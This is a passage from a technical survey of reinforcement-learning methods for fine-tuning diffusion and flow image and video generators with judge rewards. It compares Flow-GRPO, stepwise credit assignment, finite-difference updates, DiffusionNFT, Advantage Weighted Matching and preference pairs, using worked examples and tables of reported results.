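The baseline comes from the group itself, so the trainer doesn't need a running average for every prompt, as in DDPO, or a second network that predicts the reward, as in some older methods.

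Suppose a judge outputs "yes" for the first of four pictures and "no" for the other three, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The first picture's advantage is $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$, and each of the others has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. Training then raises the probability of every step that produced the first picture and lowers the probability of the steps that produced the others, giving each of those three pictures a third as much weight as the first.

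If the judge gives all four pictures the same verdict, good or bad, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the code has to avoid dividing by it.) This is common for hard prompts. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24, and if a generator succeeds 1% of the time, about 79% of such groups contain no success. In a group with exactly one success, that picture gets an advantage of 4.8, so a rare success has a large effect.

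Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in graded scores. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a difference of 0.01 that is only random error in the judge moves the weights as much as one clear yes against three clear noes.

Xue and colleagues applied the method to diffusion and flow models, and to both images and video. They gave all the rollouts in a group the same starting noise, because different starting noises made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. To save compute, they trained on a random 60% of the denoising steps. With several judges, they added up the advantages instead of the rewards, so that a judge with a wide scale would not dominate the total. They left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it protected image quality and variety.

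Xue and colleagues also describe DDPO as unstable on more than about 100 prompts. Black and colleagues did train on 398, but each was the name of an animal, while Xue and colleagues used more than 10,000 varied prompts. Xue and colleagues trained the same older generator with both methods on HPS-v2.1, a learned score of human preference. Their own method raised the score from 0.239 to 0.365, and DDPO raised it to 0.297.

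### What the reported gains came from

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, separately on three rewards. These are the results with the KL penalty:

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counts, colours and positions (GenEval) | Object detector with fixed rules | 63% | 95% |
| Words on a sign | Text reader | 59% | 92% |
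| Human preference | PickScore, a learned judge | 21.72 | 23.31 |

None of these rewards came from a VLM that answers in words. The two large gains in accuracy came from the detector and the text reader, which check facts that a program can verify. PickScore uses a different scale, so its gain is not directly comparable.

In all three rows, the measure of success is also the training reward, although Liu and colleagues used separate test prompts. Their transfer tests are better evidence that the generator learned something general. Training on prompts for two, three or four objects raised its accuracy on prompts for five or six from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark of composition, the score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for showing the right number from 0.593 to 0.675. The score for texture, which the reward did not cover, fell slightly,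 from 0.734 to 0.724.

Xue and colleagues provide evidence for VLM-based judges by training HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, on scores from VideoAlign, which uses a VLM to rate different aspects of a video. The score for visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the score for motion from 1.37 to 3.85. Again, these were the training rewards, but human artists who compared the videos also preferred those from the fine-tuned generator. VideoAlign's third score, for how well the video matches its prompt, was too unstable to use, since even a policy gradient, which can be used with any type of reward, works only if the reward ranks outputs consistently.

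Xue and colleagues also tested how coarse a reward can be. They replaced the HPS-v2.1 score with a reward of 1 for scores above 0.28 and 0 otherwise, and the image generator still learned to earn the reward more often. This reward has no useful gradient, so the result supports the claim that policy gradients can work without one. But the generator could already produce some images above the threshold before training, so this was an easier test than a prompt with no successes.

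### One reward for every step

In both methods, every denoising step in a rollout gets the same advantage. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) object in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* that the steps serve different purposes and that some make the picture worse. If an early step gives a car the wrong colour and a later one corrects it, the picture may still get a high reward, and training then reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

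Early steps settle the layout of a picture and later ones fill in its details. Savani and colleagues explain this with the ratio of signal to noise at a spatial frequency $k$, where low frequencies are broad shapes and high frequencies are fine details:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k)\propto\Big(\frac{1-t}{t}\Big)^{2}\frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}.$$

Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so $\alpha$ is positive, while noise is equally strong at all frequencies. For example, if $\alpha=2$ and we choose units in which broad shapes have $k=1$ and reach a ratio of 1 halfway through sampling, at $t=0.5$, then details ten times finer reach that ratio only at $t=0.09$, close to the end.

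The policy gradient is still correct on average when every step gets the same credit, because over enough rollouts a harmful step appears more often in bad pictures than in good ones. But equal credit adds noise, so training needs more rollouts. Developers could also train only on the steps that matter most, but Xue and colleagues got worse results with just the first 30% of the steps, which contributed the most, than with all of them.

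Savani and colleagues instead measure how much each step helps. Their method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, works as follows:

1. Generate a group of rollouts from the same starting noise.
2. At every step, make a preview of the finished picture by running the ordinary deterministic sampler from the current noisy picture to the end in five quick steps.
3. Have the judge score each preview. Call the score $r_t$.
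4. Compute the gain of each step, $g_t=r_{t-1}-r_t$, which is the preview's score after the step minus its score before.
5. Subtract the mean of all the gains in the group, across both rollouts and steps, and divide by their standard deviation. Use the result as the advantage of that step.

Suppose two three-step rollouts start from the same noise, whose preview scores 0.2. The first rollout's previews then score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and the second's score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Both final pictures score 0.9, so Flow-GRPO would get no reward signal from a group containing only these two. The gains are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4 in the first rollout and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 in the second. Normalising all six gains together gives advantages of 0.78, −1.56 and 0.78 for the first rollout and −0.62, 1.25 and −0.62 for the second. Training therefore discourages the step that made the first picture worse and encourages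 the one that most improved the second.

The gains in each rollout add up to the final score minus the score of the first preview:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t=r_0-r_T.$$

The first preview is the same for the whole group, so the rollout with the highest total gain also has the best final picture. Savani and colleagues did not normalise each step separately because the early gains are larger, and separate normalisation would magnify the small, noisy gains at the end. It also slowed training in their tests.

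The previews have to be good enough to judge. Previews made with one to three quick steps were too poor and gave noisy rewards, and using more than five steps improved them very little.

Better credit assignment across sampling steps mainly made training faster. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO earned more reward than Flow-GRPO for the same number of updates in all four settings tested. In three of them, it also earned more reward for the same training time and reached a higher final reward. The finished generators differed less. After training on PickScore, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68 with classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling. Without guidance, both scored 0.60.

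The method also needs more verdicts, because the judge has to score a preview at every step instead of one finished picture. In McAllister and colleagues' timings, a seven-billion-parameter VLM takes 35.3 milliseconds per picture. One verdict for each of the 864 pictures in a training round therefore takes about 30 seconds, out of an estimated 412 for Flow-GRPO with 10 steps. Ten verdicts per picture would take about 305 seconds, and a paid API would charge for ten times as many calls. A judge that prints only yes or no would also work poorly, since most steps would leave the answer unchanged and have a gain of zero.

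### How much of each update is noise

McAllister and colleagues criticize DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO more broadly for moving the generator, at each step, toward or away from the noise that the sampler added. That noise points in a random direction in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, and almost none of it is related to the reward. In 65,536 dimensions, for example, a random direction typically has only 1/256 of its length along any particular direction. The rest of the update changes the generator at random, which slows training and, in their view, lets features such as style drift.

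A trainer can reduce this noise by averaging over more rollouts or by choosing them better. Xue and colleagues generated up to 256 pictures per prompt and trained only on the eight best and the eight worst. The reward rose faster per update, but the extra pictures cost so much that they left this as an option. McAllister and colleagues changed the update itself. Their method, Finite Difference Flow Optimization, compares two similar pictures and moves the generator from the worse one toward the better one:

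1. Choose a prompt and draw one starting noise.
2. Run the sampler twice from that noise, with a little fresh randomness at every step. The two pictures, $x$ and $\hat x$, usually have the same layout but differ in details.
3. Compute the reward difference $\Delta R=R(\hat x)-R(x)$ and the image difference $\Delta x=\hat x-x$.
4. Rescale the image difference to $\overline{\Delta x}=\Delta x\,/\,(\|\Delta x\|_{\text{RMS}}^2+10^{-6})$, where RMS is the root mean square.
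5. At every step of both rollouts, train the velocity so that the sampler moves the picture in the direction $\Delta R\,\overline{\Delta x}$.

The sign of $\Delta R$ sets the direction, which leads from $x$ to $\hat x$ if $\hat x$ is the better picture (positive $\Delta R$) and from $\hat x$ to $x$ if it is worse (negative $\Delta R$). Step 4 divides the image difference by the square of its size. A larger change in the picture usually brings a proportionally larger change in reward, so without this division the product of the two would count the size twice. As in DDPO, clipping limits how far the generator can move before the trainer collects new rollouts.

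The product $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ estimates a reward gradient even when the reward has none. In the one-number example from the background section, where the judge answers yes above 0, the average of $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ over independent samples $x$ and $\hat x$ is 0.484, exactly twice the correct gradient of 0.242. The reward is flat on both sides of the threshold, so only pairs that fall on opposite sides show which direction increases it.

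For images, the estimate is less exact. McAllister and colleagues analyse a simplified version that adds a small random change, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to a noisy picture partway through sampling. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R\,\Delta x]\approx\sigma^2\,J J^{\top}\,\nabla\tilde R(x).$$

$\tilde R$ is the reward averaged over nearby pictures, which is smooth even if the verdict changes abruptly. The matrix $J$ describes how a small change to the noisy picture alters the finished one. Multiplying by $J^\top$ carries the gradient back to the noisy picture, as backpropagation would, but the extra factor $J$ distorts it. The result still points toward higher reward if a change made partway through sampling remains mostly unchanged in the finished picture. McAllister and colleagues argue that this usually holds, since many image-editing methods depend on it, but acknowledge counterexamples.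 Their method therefore gives up the policy gradient's guarantee of being right on average in exchange for much less noise. In one of their tests, the true reward gradient did no better than this estimate.

Comparing only two pictures makes ties a bigger problem than in a group of 24. If the judge prints "no" for both, $\Delta R$ is zero and the pair is wasted. McAllister and colleagues avoid most ties by reading the judge's logits. They show Qwen2.5-VL-7B the picture, ask whether it matches the caption, and compute

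$$R=100\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}\big).$$

In the background section's example, the two versions of a picture that both got a printed "No" would score 26.9 and 37.8, a usable difference of 10.9. The scores are based on token probabilities, but the trainer uses only their values.

McAllister and colleagues compared their method with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With PickScore as the reward, both worked well, but theirs reached a slightly higher score much sooner. With the yes-or-no VLM reward, Flow-GRPO did poorly and the gap was much wider. They then changed Flow-GRPO into their own method one part at a time, using the two rewards combined. The table shows scores for prompt matching on OneIG-Bench, a benchmark not used in the reward.

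| Version | After 200 training rounds | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| B. A with a better noisy sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| C. B with the finite-difference update | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| D. C with the same starting noise for each group | 81.11 | 83.95 |
| E. D with more prompts and two rollouts each (the full method) | 82.13 | 84.25 |

Flow-GRPO's sampler gives the network a slightly wrong noise level at each step, and at some steps it adds too much noise. The sampler in row B fixes both problems by first moving below the target noise level, then adding exactly enough noise to reach it.

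This change accounts for 3.38 of the 4.69 points by which the full method's highest score beats Flow-GRPO's. The finite-difference update in row C raises the highest score by only 0.13 points, but it raises the score after 200 rounds by 5.40. So noisy updates seem to slow policy gradients, as McAllister and colleagues argue, but they explain little of the difference in the highest score. Savani and colleagues also replaced Flow-GRPO's sampler with a cleaner one, which substantially improved both their method and the original.

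In GPU time, the full method reached a chosen level of the combined reward 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO when both used 40 denoising steps, and 5 times faster when both used 10. Part of the speedup comes from more efficient code. Each round of Flow-GRPO's official code took 75% longer than its basic operations required at 40 steps, and 87% longer at 10, while the overhead of McAllister and colleagues' code was under 10%. Using their estimates for code with no overhead, the speedups are about 11 and 3 times. They also switched off the KL penalty and classifier-free guidance for both methods, so the speedups may differ for developers who use them.

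## Training on finished outputs, weighted or paired by verdict

Policy gradients need a probability for every denoising step, which ties training to a noisy sampler. Another family of methods uses only finished outputs. The trainer generates pictures, collects a verdict on each, and trains on the pictures with a loss close to the one from pretraining. The verdict determines how much each picture counts and, in newer methods, whether training moves the generator toward it or away from it.

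Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, argue that training on finished pictures has several advantages over Flow-GRPO. The trainer can generate pictures with any sampler, including fast deterministic ones, and only has to keep the finished pictures and their rewards. The training code stays close to ordinary pretraining code. They also argue that adjusting denoising steps one by one can break the model's consistency, because the noisy pictures partway through sampling may no longer be noised versions of the finished ones.

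For a flow model, the pretraining loss on a picture $x$ is

$$\ell_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[w(t)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x)\|^2\big],\qquad x_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon,$$

where $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. Most methods in this section use this loss and differ in what they multiply it by.

### Filtering and reward-weighted regression

The simplest method, filtering, is to generate many pictures and fine-tune the model on the ones the judge accepts. Reward-weighted regression keeps every picture but gives higher-scoring ones more weight.

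Its weights come from the KL-penalised objective in the background section, whose best possible distribution is $p^*\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. A generator can learn this distribution by maximising the average log-probability of samples from it. Nobody can sample from $p^*$ directly, but weighted samples from the original generator give the same average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

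Here $Z$ is a normalising constant. The log-probability of a finished picture is unknown, so the trainer substitutes $-\ell_\theta(x)$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RWR}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\,\ell_\theta(x)\big].$$

With a yes-or-no reward, filtering is the limit of this loss as $\beta$ goes to zero.

The weights work poorly when successes are rare. Suppose one picture in a batch of 100 gets a yes. At $\beta=0.2$ it has 148 times the weight of any other picture and 60% of the total, so training depends heavily on a single example. At $\beta=1$ the 99 failures have 97% of the weight, so the generator mostly learns to reproduce pictures that failed.

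Black and colleagues compared DDPO with filtering and reward-weighted regression in 2023, using file size and aesthetic quality as rewards, and DDPO did better.

Later methods use a similar loss, but they draw new pictures from the current generator throughout training and push the generator away from bad ones. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advantage Weighted Matching* that reward-weighted regression gives even the worst picture a positive weight, so training still pulls the generator toward it.

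### DiffusionNFT

The "NFT" in DiffusionNFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning. One round works as follows:

1. Generate a group of pictures for each prompt and collect their raw rewards $R$. Zheng and colleagues used groups of 24.
2. Rescale each reward to lie between 0 and 1, using the group's mean and a normalising constant $Z_c$, such as the standard deviation of all rewards:
$$r=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{R-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{Z_c},\,-1,\,1\Big).$$
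3. Add noise to each picture and compute the target velocity $v=\epsilon-x$.
4. Predict the velocity twice, once with the generator in training ($v_\theta$) and once with a frozen copy that generated the pictures ($v_{\mathrm{old}}$). Combine the two predictions into
$$v^+=(1-b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}}+b\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}}-b\,v_\theta.$$
5. Change the weights to reduce $r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2$.
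6. Move the frozen copy's weights part of the way toward the new ones and start again.

The constant $b$ controls how far the generator moves. With $b=1$, $v^+$ is the new prediction and $v^-$ is its reflection through the old prediction. For a bad picture, the loss pulls $v^-$ toward the picture, which pushes the generator away from it.

Suppose a judge scores two pictures 0.9 and 0.1, and $Z_c=0.5$. The mean is 0.5, so the rescaled rewards are again 0.9 and 0.1. Now take a noisy picture that could equally well have come from either one, and look at a single pixel value. The good picture's target velocity there is 2 and the bad picture's is 0, so the old generator predicts the average, 1. With $b=1$, the good picture's loss is

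$$0.9\,(v_\theta-2)^2+0.1\,(2-v_\theta-2)^2,$$

which is lowest at $v_\theta=1.8$. The bad picture's loss is

$$0.1\,(v_\theta-0)^2+0.9\,(2-v_\theta-0)^2,$$

which is also lowest at 1.8. The good picture attracts the prediction and the bad one repels it, so both move it from 1 toward 1.8.

In general, Zheng and colleagues treat $r$ as the probability that a picture goes into a good pile instead of a bad one. If $\alpha$ is the probability that a given noisy picture came from the good pile, the old prediction is a mixture of what generators trained on each pile would predict:

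$$v_{\mathrm{old}}=\alpha\,v_{\mathrm{good}}+(1-\alpha)\,v_{\mathrm{bad}}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\alpha\,(v_{\mathrm{good}}-v_{\mathrm{old}})=(1-\alpha)\,(v_{\mathrm{old}}-v_{\mathrm{bad}})=\Delta.$$

Moving toward the good pile is therefore the same as moving away from the bad one. With unlimited data, the prediction that minimizes the loss is $v_{\mathrm{old}}+\frac{2}{b}\Delta$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.4, so the best prediction is 1.8 with $b=1$ and 9 with $b=0.1$, which is far beyond either picture's target. In the experiments, $b=0.1$ raised the reward faster, but training was more stable with $b$ near 1.

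Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, rewrite the loss in a way that makes its stability easier to see. Let $c=2r-1$, which runs from $-1$ to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss equals

$$b\,c\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2+b\,(b-c)\,\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the generator toward a good picture or pushes it away from a bad one, while the second keeps it near the old generator. For the bad picture above, with $b=1$, the first term has strength 0.8 and the second has strength 1.8, so the loss still has a minimum.

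Clipping weakens the pull toward rare successes. Suppose only one picture in a group of 24 passes the judge, and $Z_c$ is again 0.5. Clipping reduces the success's $c$ from 1.92 to 1. Each failure has $c=-0.083$, and the 23 failures add up to $-1.92$, so the group's update pushes away from failures almost twice as strongly as it pulls toward the success. If all the verdicts agree, every $r$ is 0.5 and the group doesn't push the generator in either direction.

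When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad pictures, the reward collapsed almost immediately. They note that for language models, by contrast, training only on accepted answers is a strong baseline. The theory doesn't predict the collapse, because fitting the good pictures perfectly would still raise the expected reward. The collapse may happen because removing the term also removes what keeps the model close to the old generator.

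Replacing the frozen copy completely after each round made training fast at first but then unstable, while replacing it very slowly made training slow. Training also collapsed when the loss gave more weight to nearly clean pictures.

*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity, and Edit-R1 pairs DiffusionNFT with a VLM judge for image editing.

### Advantage Weighted Matching

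Xue, Ge and colleagues criticize DDPO for training on noisy targets, a complaint similar to McAllister and colleagues' about noisy updates. In pretraining, the network learns to recover the clean picture from a noisy one. DDPO instead compares the noisy picture with the next one in the rollout, which is only slightly less noisy. Xue, Ge and colleagues prove that, apart from the errors of taking finite steps, raising the probability of DDPO's steps amounts to the same denoising task with a noisier target.

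The noisier target is right on average, so both versions have the same ideal solution. But it has extra variance. If the current noise level is $t$ and the next one is $s$, the extra variance in each dimension is

$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big)}.$$

This is zero if the target is the clean picture ($s=0$) and grows without limit as $s$ approaches $t$. Halfway through sampling, at $t=0.5$, it is 3.2 for a 10-step sampler and 18 for a 40-step one. (A 40-step rollout also has four times as many steps to average over.)

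Xue, Ge and colleagues tested the effect of the noisier target without any reward. They pretrained image generators on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64 with either clean or noisy targets, keeping everything else equal. The generators trained on noisy targets improved, but took considerably longer to reach the same quality.

Their own method, Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), multiplies the pretraining loss by the advantage $A$:

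$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AWM}}=\mathbb{E}\big[A(x)\,\ell_\theta(x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(t)\,\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2\big].$$

The second term is a KL penalty. Training moves the generator toward pictures with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. In the main experiments, the trainer adds noise to each picture at six different levels and makes one update per batch.

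AWM and DiffusionNFT are derived differently, but their first updates on a new batch are similar. When the current generator has just made the batch, $v_\theta$ equals $v_{\mathrm{old}}$, and both losses change the prediction in proportion to $A\,(v-v_{\mathrm{old}})$, except that DiffusionNFT clips the advantage. The methods differ more if the trainer makes further updates from the same pictures. DiffusionNFT's loss has a minimum for every picture, but when the advantage is negative, AWM's loss keeps falling as the error grows, and only the KL penalty and the small number of updates limit that growth.

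### Speed and quality compared with Flow-GRPO

Xue, Ge and colleagues report the following GPU time for two open image generators:

| Generator and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, words on a sign | 0.89 in 416 hours | 0.92 in 22 hours | 19 times |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 hours | 23.11 in 28 hours | 35 times |
| FLUX.1 Dev, words on a sign | 0.95 in 344 hours | 0.95 in 40 hours | 8.5 times |
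| FLUX.1 Dev, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 hours | 23.08 in 50 hours | 6.8 times |

On GenEval, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's 0.95 about 17 times faster and went on to reach 0.985.

The new loss explains only part of AWM's speedup over Flow-GRPO. An earlier configuration of AWM, which used classifier-free guidance and a simpler noisy sampler, had a speedup of 8 times on GenEval and 10 times on PickScore, but 24 times on the sign task. McAllister and colleagues also found that Flow-GRPO's official code is slower than it needs to be.

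Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO on four single-reward tasks. On GenEval it reached 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. DiffusionNFT also started from a lower score because it doesn't use classifier-free guidance, without which the original generator scores 0.24 instead of 0.63.

They also trained one generator on five rewards in stages and compared it with three Flow-GRPO generators, each trained on a single reward. None of these generators was trained on UnifiedReward.

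| Generator | GenEval | Words on a sign | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 3.03 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 3.18 |
| Flow-GRPO on words | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 3.15 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 3.37 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 3.49 |

DiffusionNFT nearly matches each specialist on its own task and has the best UnifiedReward score. The table doesn't show how much of this result comes from the method, because a Flow-GRPO generator trained on all five rewards might also have done well.

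Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences in an independent comparison, *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. Their own variant, which uses the pretraining loss inside a policy-gradient objective, reached 0.95 on GenEval in 90 GPU hours, 4.6 times faster than Flow-GRPO and twice as fast as DiffusionNFT. That would make DiffusionNFT only about 2.3 times faster than Flow-GRPO. In the same comparison, AWM scored 0.89 on GenEval and 0.80 on the sign task, while its developers report 0.985 and 0.96. These methods seem to depend heavily on their settings.

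Most of the speedup in that study came from the sampler. With a noisy sampler, training on finished pictures was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. With a deterministic sampler, it was 4.68 times as fast, because usable pictures took 10 steps instead of about 40. Liu and colleagues did, however, train Flow-GRPO successfully on noisy 10-step rollouts. The freedom to choose a sampler may matter more than the cleaner training target.

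Faster training can also reduce diversity faster. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a generator with *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026), a newer method of the same kind, and found that high rewards came with less diverse pictures. Adding a term that directly rewards diversity raised it by up to 29% at the same reward.

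The original DiffusionNFT and AWM experiments used rewards from detectors, text readers and learned scores such as PickScore, not from a VLM that answers in words. They show that both methods work with black-box rewards, but they don't test how errors and ties in written verdicts affect training.

### Preference pairs

A judge can sometimes pick the better of two pictures even when it cannot score either one reliably. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developed for language models, trains a model on such comparisons without computing a reward.

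DPO uses the same ideal distribution as reward-weighted regression. Solving $p^*\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ for the reward gives

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z.$$

DPO assumes that the judge prefers $x^w$ to $x^l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x^w)-r(x^l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The unknown $\log Z$ is the same for both pictures, so it cancels. Substituting the generator in training for $p^*$ gives a loss that contains only probabilities:

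$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l)}\Big).$$

A diffusion model can't compute these probabilities, so Diffusion-DPO again uses the denoising loss. *FlowPRO* (2026), which applies preference training to robot control, gives a version for flow models. It replaces each log-ratio term, including its factor of $\beta$, with

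$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)-\ell_\theta(x)\big),$$

which is positive if the fine-tuned generator denoises $x$ better than the original does.

For example, let $\beta=100$ and suppose the original generator has a loss of 1.00 on both pictures. After some training, the loss is 0.98 on the winner and 1.01 on the loser. The difference inside the sigmoid is $50\times(0.02+0.01)=1.5$, so the implied probability of preferring the winner has risen from 50% to 82%. As this probability approaches 1, the pair influences training less.

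The value is also 1.5 if the loss rises to 1.01 on the winner and 1.04 on the loser. The generator has become worse at denoising both pictures, but DPO scores this as equal progress because it trains only on differences.

Rankings are practical with VLM and LLM judges because they don't require a consistent rating scale across prompts, and the trainer can leave out ties. The judge can even be a closed model that returns only "image 2 is better". But a ranking doesn't show whether both images failed. If the prompt asks for a dolphin riding a bike and neither image contains one, the pair still has a winner, and training moves the generator toward it.

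In *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback*, Furuta and colleagues (2024) showed early on that AI feedback can supply the labels for this kind of offline training. They wanted generated videos to show objects falling and interacting realistically. Automatic measures, such as text-similarity scores and the amount of motion, often disagreed with people's judgments. Yes-or-no feedback from Gemini, a VLM, gave the largest improvements in both AI and human evaluations.

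In 2025, Wang and colleagues chose their training pairs using both UnifiedReward's scores and its comparisons, which makes pairs with no clear winner less likely.

### Fixed pairs and new pairs

Diffusion-DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the cost of judging is predictable. The trainer can label the pairs once, have people check them, and reuse them for several generators. Training on new outputs requires verdicts throughout the run. Zheng and colleagues scored 1,152 pictures per round, so a thousand such rounds would take more than a million verdicts, which is practical with a local detector but expensive with a paid API.

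Fixed pairs show only the mistakes of the generator that made them. As training fixes those mistakes, the pairs become less informative, and they can't penalise new mistakes that training introduces. Periodically generating and labelling new pairs can reduce this problem.

None of the comparisons above tests fixed pairs against new ones with the same judge and loss, but two related results favour recent outputs. In DiffusionNFT, updating the copy of the model that generates images very slowly made training stable but too slow to be practical. Lee and colleagues added old rollouts to the training data of a method that uses reward gradients, and found a slightly worse balance between reward and variety. However, DiffusionNFT was unstable when the copy was kept fully up to date, which suggests that the newest possible data is not always best.

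### A bound instead of the exact likelihood

The main objection to these methods is that the denoising loss is not the log-probability of a picture. With the right weighting of noise levels, it gives a bound:

$$-\log p_\theta(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x)\|^2\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

This bound is enough for good pictures, because reducing the loss raises the minimum probability a picture can have. It is less reassuring for bad pictures, because increasing the loss lowers that minimum but may leave the probability itself unchanged. Diffusion-DPO needs the bound for both pictures in a pair, and it adds another approximation by moving the average over noise levels outside the logarithm to save computation. Zheng and colleagues argue that such approximations bias training.

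Xue, Ge and colleagues reply that the gap between the bound and the exact value is relatively small in practice. Their stronger argument is a proof that, when the current generator has just made the pictures, the gradient of the advantage-weighted loss at each noise level equals DDPO's on average, up to a positive scaling factor. This holds for bad pictures as well as good ones, so using finished pictures does not by itself move training in a different direction from DDPO. The proof ignores the error from taking finite sampling steps and does not cover later updates from the same batch.

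DiffusionNFT avoids the objection in another way, because its derivation uses only averages of velocities and needs no likelihood. However, Lee and colleagues show that it only approximates the KL-penalised objective, and suggest that this may be why it needs a slowly updated copy of the model to stay stable.

Choi and colleagues tested the bound by holding the policy-gradient objective fixed and changing how they estimated the likelihood. With the same noisy sampler and no guidance, the bound gave a GenEval score of 0.90, only slightly lower than the 0.92 from step probabilities. The bound also made it possible to use a deterministic sampler, which raised the score to 0.96. Four different objectives then scored between 0.94 and 0.96, including one without clipping or division by the standard deviation.

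In Choi and colleagues' tests, the weighting $(1-t)/t$, which makes the loss a true bound on the likelihood, trained poorly. Equal weights for all noise levels worked well, as did weights that adapt to the size of the error. Xue, Ge and colleagues also got better results with $w(t)=1$ or $w(t)=t$. The versions that work best therefore don't use the bound meant to justify them, and a stable training signal explains their success better than an accurate likelihood does.

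### What these methods share with the others

Lee and colleagues show that many reward fine-tuning methods, despite their different derivations, train the generator toward the same kind of target. They describe a generator by its score function, $s_t(x)=\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, which gives the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. A flow model's velocity converts directly into it:

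$$s_t(x)=-\frac{(1-t)\,v_t(x)+x}{t}.$$

For the KL-penalised objective, the ideal score function is the original one plus a correction:

$$s_t^*(x)=s_t^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla_x V_t(x).$$

$V_t(x)$ measures the expected reward if generation continues from the noisy picture $x$. The correction $\nabla_xV_t$ is unknown, so each method has to estimate it. If it were known, the generator could learn the ideal score function by ordinary regression.

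Policy gradient methods estimate the gradient of the expected reward by multiplying the final reward by the noise that the sampler added. In this account, DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO all use this estimator, but differ in how much they weight each step and how closely they keep the generator to its previous weights. Methods that differentiate the reward estimate the same quantity from the reward's own gradient.

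DiffusionNFT and Diffusion-DPO do not fit this framework exactly. DiffusionNFT reweights the pretraining target instead of adding an estimated correction to the score function, and Diffusion-DPO trains on fixed preferences, which the framework doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues also treat AWM separately. The closest connection is reward-weighted regression, which fits the same ideal distribution by giving more weight to better pictures.

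The framework also helps decide how to allocate rollouts. Policy-gradient estimates are noisiest near the end of sampling, when the picture is almost clean. Object counts and positions depend mostly on the early steps, so Lee and colleagues concentrated their extra rollouts on those steps when training on GenEval. They reached 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the compute used by TempFlow-GRPO, an improved version of Flow-GRPO, although they took that baseline's progress from a published graph instead of rerunning it.

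Estimates from reward gradients vary less from sample to sample, but many methods compute them on a quick guess at the finished picture. Early in sampling, that guess is poor enough to bias the estimates.

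## Backpropagating through the judge's token probabilities

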